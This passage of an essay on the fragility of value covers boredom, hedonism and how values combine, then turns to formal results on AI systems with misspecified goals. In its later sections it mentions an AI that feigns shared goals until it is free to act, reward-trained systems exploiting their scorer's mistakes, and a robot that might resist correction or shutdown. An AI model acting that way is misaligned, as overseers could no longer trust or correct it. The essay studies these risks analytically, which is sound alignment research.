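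It also suggests why evolution might have made c negative. A simple search program can get stuck in a local optimum, as Dai thought a creature without boredom might. Simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse option, can escape and find a better optimum. Boredom might similarly make people leave situations that are comfortable but not the best available.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. A constant adds the same amount to every option, so it can't by itself change which one the agent prefers. Boredom would also have to make the agent willing to try options that look worse. And simulated annealing accepts worse options often early on and less often later, so that it can settle on a good one. A mind that copied the method would be restless at first and contented later, which is close to what *Utopic Nightmares* proposed.

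A commenter replied that no mind can safely settle, because the only way to find out whether a peak is the highest is to walk a long way from it, and the landscape may change, as it did for the dinosaurs. *Utopic Nightmares* answered that minds with complete control over their sensations needn't search, because they could redefine the landscape so that wherever they stood was the highest point. That works if height means how good a mind feels, but it doesn't change V. A hedonist would ask why anyone already enjoying the best possible future needs a million possible futures.

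The essay's more cautious argument is that people shouldn't remove boredom until they are sure why they have it. The original poster agreed and was willing to wait. But if people came to understand boredom, this argument would give them no reason to keep it.

### Oysters, potatoes and the experience machine

The best-known philosophical cases against hedonism each test something other than whether variety matters, though they seem to show that it does. In one, from Roger Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), a soul in heaven must choose between two lives on Earth. The composer Joseph Haydn will live to 77, write wonderful music and enjoy success, popularity and travel. An oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like that of somebody floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. Pearce's website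 reproduces the passage as BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*.

If a year as Haydn contains a thousand times as much pleasure as a year as the oyster, the oyster will have had more pleasure in total after 77,000 years. People who would still choose Haydn's life deny that any amount of mild pleasure could outweigh what he had. Crisp is sympathetic to hedonism, and in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) he urged philosophers to take it more seriously.

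Parfit (2004) makes a similar comparison in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, first published in 1986. He imagines choosing between another hundred years in ecstasy and an endless life with nothing bad in it and nothing good except "muzak and potatoes". He would prefer the century, and thinks no length of the drab life could be as good for him. He likewise finds it hard to believe that an enormous number of people with only muzak and potatoes would be better than ten billion with excellent lives. *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't* attributes this reaction to a failure of imagination, and suggests that readers may be picturing something like a medieval peasant.

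Both cases compare a large quantity of something mediocre with something excellent. A mind without boredom repeats the best experience it knows, which isn't mediocre. Somebody could choose Haydn's life over the oyster's, and a century of ecstasy over an eternity of potatoes, and still prefer endless ecstasy to all of them.

Parfit explains his reaction by suggesting that a change can make the world worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, even if the people affected gain a great deal overall. In his example, the world loses Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, then Verona. A universe that replays one experience has lost all the best things except one. But Parfit also considers the idea that the best has more value than any amount of what is nearly as good, and a mind that took this literally might play only Mozart forever. He is unsure of the whole approach. Music ranges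 fairly smoothly from Mozart down to muzak, so such a sharp ranking is hard to defend, and he admits that the view sometimes seems crazy to him.

Nozick's experience machine tests whether anything matters besides how life feels from the inside. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, quotes a 1989 version in which users can program the rest of their lives, with help from a library of suggestions, and won't remember having plugged in. Users can have as much variety as they like, so a person who refuses may want contact with reality and not care about novelty. Hedonists usually reply that plugging in would be best, and that people who refuse are afraid of a malfunction or biased towards the life they already have.

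To isolate repetition, the angel would have to offer the soul a choice between Haydn's whole life and 77 years of his happiest afternoon, with every replay feeling like the first. Even then, someone might reject the repeated afternoon for the sake of love or achievement, because it contains no friendship longer than an afternoon and at most a few pages of music. It is hard to remove variety from a life without also removing other things people value.

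### A hedonist who values variety

Some hedonists think repetition is a loss. Ben Bramble starts from the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of Porky, a man who spends many years having sex with pigs. Porky enjoys himself enormously and never suffers from pain, loneliness or boredom, but he has no human friends or interesting knowledge. His life doesn't seem to be going well for him, however long it lasts.

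Bramble gives two reasons why a hedonist can agree. First, the pleasures of love, learning and art may be more intense than they appear, because people enjoying them are paying attention to something else. Second, a pleasure adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes if it feels exactly like one the person has already had. Porky's pleasures soon repeat, whereas each friendship and great novel brings a new kind of pleasure.

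This view seems to undervalue simple pleasures, such as a morning coffee or the scent of a favourite flower. Bramble replies that many of them are subtly different each time, and that the rest are useful because they refresh people and keep them going until something new comes along. He accepts that variety also prevents boredom, but speculates that people get bored partly because they sense that an activity has few new pleasures left to offer. If he is right, people who removed their boredom would lose an accurate sign of when to look for new pleasures elsewhere.

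Bramble's position is unusual among hedonists. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp takes hedonism to include the claim that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. On that definition, a repeat that is just as pleasant must be just as good. Bramble requires only that two people with the same pleasures and pains are equally well off, which allows novelty to affect how good a pleasure is.

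Travis Timmerman and Felipe Pereira replied in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) by asking what Bramble should say about repeated pain. If repeated pains count and repeated pleasures don't, his theory treats the two in implausibly different ways. If neither counts, then for someone who has already felt every pleasure and pain there is, an eternity of bliss would be no better than an eternity of agony.

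Repeated pain is an awkward case for anyone who thinks a repeated experience loses nearly all its worth. Almost nobody would say that a machine that replays the worst possible experience forever does hardly any harm after the first time. Defenders of variety can treat pleasure and pain differently, but they need a reason. They might say that a victim needs relief every time, while a person loses little by missing the billionth replay of an ecstasy.

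### One experience or two?

A successor could also repeat the best experience in many minds at once. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences (Duplication) rather than sharing one (Unification).

His ethical argument is that copying a brain in severe pain seems to create more pain. Under Unification, torturing somebody would add no pain to the world if an exact copy of their brain state already existed elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure.

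He also argues that Unification would undermine science. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1. We can trust our own reading because such mistakes are rare. But if identical experiences counted only once, there would be just as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7.

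Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. A surgeon swaps matching parts of the brains, one small part at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, you don't cross the table at any particular moment, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides from the start. Bostrom replied that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say is which.

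Unification would support Yudkowsky's verdict on the repetitive future without appealing to boredom. It applies to copies at different times as well as in different places, so a universe that replayed one moment forever would contain only one moment of experience. A commenter on *Utopic Nightmares* used a similar idea against the society of identical people. If two copies of a mind count for no more than one, a society that wants more happiness has to make its members different. But any difference in experience would be enough, even a pixel of a slightly different shade, so Unification doesn't explain why people want the kind of novelty Yudkowsky described.

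If Duplication is true, there are twice as many experiences, but they may not have twice the value. As *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life* points out, a person could accept that running two copies of their mind would produce two experiences and still not care about having the second. Bostrom's example of the copied brain in pain suggests that people do count duplicates when the experience is bad. The remaining question is whether they should also count duplicates when the experience is good, which Timmerman and Pereira asked about repeats within one life.

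### Bored onlookers

Porky never gets bored, and neither does Peer with his table legs, yet both lives can still seem sadly limited. Defenders of variety conclude that people object to repetition itself, not just to the boredom it usually causes.

Hedonists can reply that the reader may be bored even if nobody in the story is. Someone who imagines the millionth replay of an experience pictures it from outside, like a person who has watched the same film too often. But if the replay is exact, the mind in the story has no memory of earlier ones, so the millionth feels like the first. Nobody experiences the whole series, so only the onlooker finds it monotonous.

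Onlookers can be poor judges. A million identical tortures would be just as monotonous to contemplate, but the last one would be no less terrible. People have held their newborn children billions of times in much the same way, and later parents don't seem to get less out of it. Defenders of variety can answer that those parents and children were different people who lived different lives.

The hedonists' reply offers an explanation of the intuition but doesn't show that it is mistaken. On Yudkowsky's account, what people value depends on what they would still want after hearing every argument, including this one. Some might decide that they had objected only because they imagined being bored themselves. Others might understand that nobody in the repetitive future would be bored and still want the universe to contain more than one good experience.

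## Whether one missing value removes all worth or only some

The thought experiment about boredom works only if human values combine so that the absence of one removes the worth of the others. Yudkowsky never stated a rule for combining them, though his comparison with a telephone number suggests a very strict one.

### Ten values, one of them missing

Suppose there are ten equally important values, each scored from 0 to 1, and a future scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth. That future is worth 0.9 if worth is the average of the scores and 0 if it is their product. A perfect future is worth 1 either way. Other rules give results in between. For example, averaging the square roots of the scores and then squaring the result gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Under this rule, the first small amount of a value counts for more than the last.

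The rules also differ about a value that is weak but not absent.

| Rule | Tenth value scores 0 | Tenth value scores 0.01 | Tenth value scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Average of square roots, squared | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Product | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Only the product makes a future worthless when one value is missing. But it can't be quite what Yudkowsky had in mind, because it makes all ten values critical, and he claimed only that more than one was. A mixed rule that averages seven of the values and multiplies the result by novelty, contact with reality and consciousness fits his words better. Under this rule, a future without novelty is worth 0, and one that lacks only one of the seven averaged values is worth 6/7, or about 0.86.

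Humour seems to belong with the seven. Friends who never joked could still love each other, play music and make discoveries. Their friendships would probably suffer, so the loss might be more than a seventh, but it is hard to see why that would remove the value of everything else.

Novelty is harder to classify because losing it means losing other goods too, as with Haydn's endlessly repeated afternoon. If the repetitive future satisfies four of the ten values, even the plain average is only 0.4.

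Getting from 0.4 to 0 requires the further assumption that repeats are worth almost nothing. In the earlier example, that was true for the judge who halved an experience's worth with every repeat, but not for the one who gave every repeat half the worth of the first experience. Novelty therefore seems to act as a multiplier, but people can reasonably disagree about how small the multiplier gets. Consciousness is a better candidate for a strict zero, because without it nobody would enjoy anything else.

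### *No Easy Eutopia*

*No Easy Eutopia*, an August 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, is the most thorough recent work on how values combine. It comes from Forethought, a research group that studies how to handle the arrival of very powerful AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much of the best possible future humanity would get if it survived but made no special effort to aim for the best.

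Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. They give extinction a value of 0 and the "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A "eutopia" is worth at least 0.9, and a "mostly-great future" at least 0.5.

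Moorhouse and MacAskill's main test case is what they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this future could still miss most of what is possible, in ways its inhabitants might never notice, though most readers would probably call it at least mostly great. It could be too small, when flourishing people might have filled whole galaxies, or it could rest on a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well. If only conscious experience matters, rich lives full of achievement might waste resources that could have supported machines in permanent bliss, but if autonomy and growth matter too, a future of blissful machines might lose nearly all value.

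To explain how one flaw could do so much damage, they suggest that the value of a future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones could then fall far short, and so could a varied world of happy, engineered drones. Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible future, is worth 0.48. By that standard, only about one future in 65 is mostly great.

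Much of this result comes from the assumptions. Averaging the same five factors instead of multiplying them would make about 69% of futures mostly great. Multiplying them but letting all five rise and fall together would make about 13% mostly great. The factors may well move together, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds properly might also be wise about freedom and happiness. The model clearly illustrates what fragility would look like, but it doesn't establish whether human values work this way.

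One reader of the essay pointed out that the model's factors, which lie between 0 and 1, can never produce a future worse than extinction, even though people might spread suffering wildlife across the universe or punish wrongdoers cruelly and forever. Another thought that extreme fragility would make it pointless to fix any single flaw, since many others would remain. With a hundred factors instead of five, the average future would be worth less than one part in 10^30, and repairing a few would still leave it nearly worthless. MacAskill agreed about a hundred factors but thought the objection much weaker for five.

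The essay's best support for multiplication is an analogy with a single life. Somebody may have good relationships, enough money and a career they love, but also severe depression or chronic pain. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this person's wellbeing might be much closer to a typical person's than to that of the luckiest people alive. That seems plausible, but typical lives are usually well worth living. The analogy therefore supports a rule under which one bad score greatly reduces the total value, but gives little support to a rule under which it removes all of it.

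### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts very few of the likely futures (for example, fewer than 1%) as mostly great, and "easygoing" if it counts many. They argue that most plausible views are fussy, including many that look easygoing at first.

The Forethought essay starts with linear views, on which each region of the universe adds its own value whatever the others contain. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. To come close to the best possible outcome, a civilisation would also have to use its resources in nearly the best way, because the best uses may be far better than ordinary good ones. The essay cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least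 twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds very different from ours might be capable of much more intense experiences.

On a linear view, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value for the resources it uses. It might be a planet with a long history, or a moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. The best future would then contain as many copies of it as possible.

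The essay therefore supports Yudkowsky only in part. On linear views, it matters which experience is repeated, but repeating it does not make it worth less. Anyone who thinks that repeats are worth less must reject these views, because they value each region independently of what other regions contain. If the best arrangement were a whole planet, each copy could contain plenty of variety, but the universe would still consist of the same planet repeated billions of times.

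A person who thinks repeats lose their worth holds something closer to a bounded view, on which value has a maximum. The judge who halved the worth of each repeat took such a view of any single experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are fussy, though they seem easygoing because a civilisation might get near the maximum with only some of the available resources. If the maximum applies to the universe as a whole, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, then humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that flattens out is almost a straight line, so the view works like a linear one.

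The maximum could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on whether good and bad things are valued separately or offset against each other first. Suppose that one star system of good lives is worth half the maximum, and one star system of terrible lives is equally bad. A civilisation fills 10^22 star systems, all of them good except one. If the good and the bad are valued separately and then added, the good systems are worth almost the whole maximum and the bad one takes away half of it, so the future is worth at most about half the maximum. If the bad system is first subtracted from the good ones and the remainder is then valued, the future is worth almost the whole maximum.

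A view that adds up good and bad things separately is therefore fussy about the presence of bad things rather than the absence of good ones. A repetitive future without suffering would meet that standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that on such a view it is easy to get near the maximum if one counts only the good things.

Subtracting the bad from the good before valuing the total is an easygoing view, meaning that it makes a mostly-great future easy to reach, but it faces several objections. Suppose a million galaxies of terrible lives are exactly balanced by a larger number of galaxies of good ones, so the whole is no better than extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the future mostly great, which seems absurd. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, the view may also favour extinction, because even a small chance of an enormous disaster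 could outweigh a large chance of a eutopia.

These are serious problems, but linear views have one at least as bad. On these views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this can seem fanatical. They also consider only views on which any two futures can be compared, and someone might reasonably think that some very different futures can't be.

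Someone unsure which view is right could average the values they assign. In one of the essay's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on each of two bounded views and 0.0001 on a linear view. Weighted equally, these average about 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods give the linear view more influence over choices between good futures, which would lower the average.

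### Far below the best is not the same as worthless

Even if nearly every moral view is fussy, a future that falls far below the best could still be extremely good. MacAskill (2025) says in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, that a future might be wonderful compared with the present and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. When a reader suggested expecting a roughly neutral future, Moorhouse replied that a future worth a minute fraction of the best might sound barren, but the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

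Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, imagines a group of people whose hobby is making paperclips. They are kind, honest and unusually productive, and they come to own most of the universe without cheating anyone. Everyone else lives well and has plenty of space, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste of potential, but very different from a machine killing everybody. If the hobbyists took 99.99% of the 20 billion galaxies, other people would still have two million. On a linear view, that is at most 0.01% of the best feasible future, but it is vastly more than humanity has now.

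In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky doesn't separate how much worth a future contains from what fraction that is of the worth in the best possible future. He says a future without the right values will contain "almost nothing of worth", which describes an amount. But many of the reasons people give for fragility concern the fraction that would be lost. When the best possible future is astronomically large, a tiny fraction of its worth can be a very large amount.

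The same is true of the repetitive future. Suppose an excellent experience is worth 10 points the first time and a millionth of that each time after that. A trillion repeats would be worth 10 million points, as much as a million excellent experiences that were all new. A trillion different experiences worth 7 points each would be about 700,000 times better. Somebody with these values should be appalled by the waste, but shouldn't call the repetitive future worthless. Calling it worthless would require the worth of repeats to keep shrinking towards nothing, as it did for the judge who halved it each time.

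The distinction also affects what people should do. In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and similar catastrophes, and the future is worth 10% of the best possible future if it does. Removing the whole risk would gain 2% of the value of the best future (20% of 10%). Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% of the missing 90%), which is 36 times as much. Raising its worth from 10% to 12.5% would gain as much as removing the risk. But if flawed futures were worth nothing, saving humanity for one of them would gain nothing.

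### Variety without worth

A future might be varied and still be terrible. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, suspects that much of people's dislike of a universe full of paperclips comes from paperclips being "so samey". He compares it with a future in which competition favours agents who care only about growth and power, which he calls locusts. This future might not be monotonous, since the locusts could keep adapting to one another and form something like an ecosystem. He thinks it might also contain consciousness, if any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective agent is conscious. But he thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, and that this is reason enough not to simply let it happen.

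Variety by itself adds little. Carlsmith writes in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that Hanson expects competition among AIs to produce a complex and interesting ecosystem. That would be little comfort if its members made only office supplies. A machine could also fill the universe with random digits that never settled into a repeating pattern and differed from galaxy to galaxy, yet hardly anyone would think the universe had gained anything. Carlsmith mentions that Yudkowsky finds a random arrangement of matter boring.

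One could reply that randomness is the wrong sort of variety. In the LessWrong discussion *Complexity based moral values*, a participant who connects complexity with what people find worthwhile agrees that we don't count something entirely random as complex. They also think a life spent breaking encryption codes would be respectable, even though it would mean taking pleasure in "really difficult nonsense". That may be right, but the life would be respectable because of the person's effort and understanding. The code's scrambled output is no more valuable than the random digits.

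Variety is also poor evidence that anybody had complex values. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) gives the example of plankton. Selection for survival and reproduction has made plankton enormously diverse, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, where one might expect a single best kind to replace all the others. Simple goals and rules can also produce complexity. A program that wants only to win at Go may play extraordinarily complex games. In the Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules, one pattern of just five cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down.

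Complex values can also lead to a simple future, as Wei Dai argued in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010). He imagined an alien that has every human value but also wants to fill the universe with orgasmium. This desire outweighs all its other values by orders of magnitude. As long as the alien cannot act on this desire, it behaves much like a person. But if a superintelligence inherits the alien's values, it will make the universe very simple, even though no human value is missing.

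Dai thought something similar might be true of people. Most of what they want seems easy to satisfy with one galaxy's resources, and only a few desires may keep growing as more resources become available. Suppose nine values are worth one point each and need only one galaxy between them, while a tenth is worth another point for every galaxy devoted to it. With 20 billion galaxies, a machine that had only the tenth value would lose nine points out of about 20 billion. Dai suggested that a machine with just the few values that keep growing might therefore achieve almost everything people want.

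As he acknowledged, this works only if the values are added together. If one of the nine multiplies the tenth, leaving out that one could remove all 20 billion points. Novelty might be such a value. A person may need only a limited amount of it, but the worth of everything else in a very large future could depend on its presence.

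## Whether slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future

A machine that learned its values from people would be more likely to get many of them slightly wrong than to lack one completely, as the mind without boredom does. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that human faces could also be called fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet programs that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. She included eight unselected pictures from a website that generates faces. She had once seen a face there made of neon green goo, but she reported that almost none of the site's faces are obviously misshapen.

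A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept believing value is fragile even after the methods changed. If AI learns her values as well as it has learned faces, she thinks it might carry them out better than she does. She makes an exception for a machine that only pretends to share its trainers' goals until it is free to act, since its real goals could be almost anything.

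Nate Soares replied that he would be impressed when the picture a program rates as most face-like looks human. Face generators of this kind consist of two networks trained against each other. One produces pictures, and the other scores how much they look like real photographs. The first network produces typical faces, but a search through all possible pictures for the one the second network scores highest would probably find something grotesque. Soares worries that a powerful AI would treat its learned values like that score and look for whatever future scores highest.

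Others replied that nobody uses face generators that way. One of them generated the face at the centre of a program's range, roughly its most typical one, and it looked like a normal human being. Soares's defenders said that typical results were irrelevant, because someone who wants a really good essay has little use for the most typical one, and a system meant to do better than people has to search for things that score well. Reinforcement learning already does this, and programs trained that way often learn to exploit mistakes in whatever is scoring them.

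The analogy therefore supports Grace's view if future machines mostly imitate people, and Soares's if they mostly maximise a learned score. One participant added that a picture designed to excite a person's own face-recognition circuits as strongly as possible would probably look bizarre too. Human values might fail in the same way if somebody maximised a person's immediate reactions, which is one reason Yudkowsky wanted machines to inherit the standards people use to correct those reactions.

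### Leaving a value out and giving it too little weight

A simple example shows how much the type of error matters. Suppose one unit of resources is divided between the quality of a future's experiences, x, and their variety, y, so that x + y = 1. The future's true worth is √(xy), which is zero if either is missing. An equal split is best and gives a worth of 0.5.

A mind that values only quality sets x to 1 and y to 0, and its future is worth nothing. Another mind values both quality and variety but gives variety far too little weight, maximising x^0.9 × y^0.1. It sets x to 0.9 and y to 0.1, so its future is worth √0.09, or 0.3. Other weights give the following results.

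| Weight on variety | Worth of the future | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

This example multiplies the two values together, which is the kind of rule most favourable to Yudkowsky's argument. Even so, a mind that gives variety only a fifth of the weight it should have still achieves more than half of the possible value. The loss becomes nearly total only as that weight approaches zero.

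Grace asked what values could be close enough to human values for a well-trained AI to have them, yet still be an absolute disaster. A different error in the same example provides an answer. A mind that maximises 0.51x + 0.49y gives the two values almost equal weight, but adds them instead of multiplying them. Moving resources from variety to quality always raises its score slightly, so it moves everything, and the true worth is again zero.

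Training might not reveal this mistake. If all the examples the mind learned from devoted between 40% and 60% of resources to variety, its scores would never differ from the true worth by more than about 0.012. The two formulas differ greatly only in extreme cases, which are where the mind's choices lead. But human writing also describes people who have everything except variety and are either miserable or, like Peer, content in a way that horrifies the reader. A system that learned from such writing would have examples that help to distinguish the formulas.

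Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove more generally that for any efficient outcome that people would consider terrible, there is a goal that includes every human value and still leads to that outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can increase one valued thing without reducing another. They assume that more of each valued thing is always better and that the possible amount of each is limited.

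Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Under some trade-offs between the two, its best plan is to buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction from them. They prove only that such goals exist. Estimating how often training would produce one requires assumptions about which goals training tends to produce, and they leave that for later work.

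### A theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies goals that omit something altogether. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum level. The person gives a robot a goal that covers only some of the attributes.

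They first prove that if the robot eventually settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute its goal includes. This is why a mind that values only quality cuts variety to zero.

How bad this is depends on the floor and on how the attributes combine. One of their examples is a content-recommendation website whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The site's true worth is the sum of its scores on these four attributes, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The best site scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. Suppose the robot's goal covers only revenue and engagement, and no score can go below zero. The robot will raise those two to about 7.1 each and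 reduce diversity and well-being to zero. The total is then 14.1, about 71% of the best possible, because in this example a lot of one good thing can make up for the absence of another.

Their main theorem says when an omission can be as costly as one likes. Write U(s) for the true worth of a state s, and C(s) for its cost, where a state is affordable if C(s) is at most 0. The theorem requires that, for every level of worth u, the set

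{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. Roughly, this means that if someone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either unaffordable or worth less than u. Diminishing returns make this more likely, because the robot then gives up more and more of what matters for smaller and smaller gains. If the condition holds, and the floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough, then maximising the incomplete goal will eventually push the true worth down to u or below, however low u is. This is true whichever attributes the goal covers, as long as it leaves at least one out.

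The philosopher Sven Neth thinks these conditions miss what usually goes wrong. *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which people value the sum of happiness and beauty, neither of which can fall below zero, but a robot maximises happiness alone. The best possible total is about 6.6. If the world starts with 2 units of each, it ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than the original total of 4. If it starts with 3 of each, the robot makes it much worse. The example satisfies the compactness condition, yet leaving out beauty is harmful in one case and mildly beneficial in the other, because beauty cannot fall below zero and this limits the damage the robot can do.

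Neth also objects that the condition excludes any scale of value with a lowest point. This limits how the theorem applies to boredom, because variety can't fall below zero. Someone who thinks a painless, repetitive universe is merely worth zero can't use the theorem to show that it would be arbitrarily bad.

Neth proposes weaker conditions. If the best possible future would contain at least some of what the goal leaves out, a robot that maximises the goal will fall short of that future. Few people would deny that this happens when the goal leaves out variety. To show that the robot will make the world worse than it is now, Neth needs a stronger assumption. Some omitted attribute must currently be above its floor, and every possible future in which that attribute is at its floor must be worse than the present.

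Applied to boredom, this assumption means that any future without variety would be worse than the world today, however vast and blissful. Hedonists reject that, and so might someone who thinks repeated experiences keep even a millionth of their value. The mathematics is sound, but accepting the assumption already means accepting most of what Yudkowsky wanted the thought experiment to show.

Both papers also discuss remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot does no damage if it leaves everything outside its goal as it found it. People can also keep revising the goal as the world changes, provided the robot moves slowly enough for them to react and doesn't resist. In the model, combining these methods eventually leads to the best possible outcome. Neth replies that people usually leave things out of a goal because they can't measure them, so it's also hard to tell whether the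 robot has changed them. He suggests stopping the robot when things seem to be getting worse, though that works only if it lets people switch it off.

### What counts as close

In an earlier post, Grace had similarly said that the danger depended on how fast AI gained influence compared with how fast people could correct its mistakes. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, replied that much of the debate about fragility was confused because people left such assumptions unstated.

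On Turner's account, fragility is how much the worth of the future changes when the motives of its most powerful agents change a little and everything else stays the same. This depends on what those agents can do and what surrounds them. One person may imagine a single machine that seizes control and can never be corrected, while another imagines AI spreading gradually through an economy full of laws and competing interests. They could agree exactly on how wrong an AI's values are and still disagree about whether value is fragile. Turner also pointed out that the original claim isn't specifically about AI, since humanity itself could steer towards a good future.

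John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed that the answer depends on the situation but thought people could capture this by defining "slightly wrong" more clearly. Two goals that seem nearly identical to a human may be far apart in the terms a neural network uses to describe the world, and vice versa. He therefore wanted to ask under which measures of distance human values are fragile. If one machine takes over, the relevant measure probably depends on which things the machine treats as similar. If companies run by AI compete, equally profitable outcomes may count as close even when they are very different for the people living in them.

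The example of quality and variety shows why the measure matters. Judged by weights alone, 0.51x + 0.49y is much closer to an even balance than x^0.9 × y^0.1, but it leads to a future worth nothing, while x^0.9 × y^0.1 leads to one worth 0.3.

Cross and colleagues show that how often a machine's judgments agree with ours can be a very poor measure of how close its values are to ours. They imagine an AI controlling two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People give the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes the trains crash. The AI agrees about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, so it crashes the trains. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and a machine could agree with people about 99.9% of them and still aim for the worst. More generally, if people consider no outcome perfect, a single misjudged outcome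 is enough to allow a disaster.

Allowing for gradual differences doesn't help. Cross and colleagues consider a world that varies continuously and a test that checks whether the machine's values are within some tolerance of human ones almost everywhere. However strict the test is, some disastrous goal passes it. Such a goal can closely match human values nearly everywhere but give the highest value to the worst possible state, in a very thin spike. They admit that such a goal isn't very natural and that most goals passing a strict test may be fine. These results are about the worst goal that fits the evidence, whereas Grace's argument was about the goals training usually produces.

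Wentworth sketched a model of what makes some errors costlier than others. Start from the best possible state of the world, W*, and let dᵢ be how far the actual state W is from it in direction i. If the directions are chosen so that they don't affect one another, then for small changes the worth of the world is approximately

u(W) ≈ u(W*) − ½ Σ λᵢdᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the curvature in direction i, or how sharply worth falls as the world moves that way. People may hardly care about some directions, such as the exact colour of houses, and a machine could make large mistakes there with almost no loss of worth, but even a small mistake in a direction with high curvature could be serious. Whether value is fragile then depends on where a mistaken goal and physical limits allow the world to go.

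In the example of quality and variety, the only direction is the split between them, and λ is 2, so by the model a future that is off by d from the equal split is worth about 0.5 − d². For an error of 0.1 this gives 0.49, which is almost exactly right. For an error of 0.5, which means no variety, it gives 0.25, while the true figure is zero. Wentworth said the model had a very long list of problems, and this is one. The model is useful for thinking about the small errors Grace had in mind but can't be trusted for the complete omissions in *Value is Fragile*.

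### Whether the future must be pushed to extremes

Carlsmith returned to the subject in 2024 to ask how much the argument depends on extreme optimisation. It hardly matters how hard a mind that wants paperclips optimises, because even a half-hearted effort to make them does nothing for human flourishing. But paperclips are a poor stand-in for values that are only slightly wrong. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. In most situations it would behave much like an AI that understood them correctly. Carlsmith thinks something fairly extreme is needed to end that similarity, though he considers it an open question how extreme.

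The harm from a small error in scoring can depend on how many options a machine searches. Suppose a machine chooses among possible futures whose true worth is spread evenly between 0 and 1. It scores them all correctly, except that one in a million is worthless but gets a score of 2. If the machine looks at 100 futures and picks the one with the highest score, its choice will be worth about 0.99 on average, with only a one-in-10,000 chance of being a worthless future scored 2. If it looks at 10 million, it will almost certainly come across at least one of these worthless futures and choose it.

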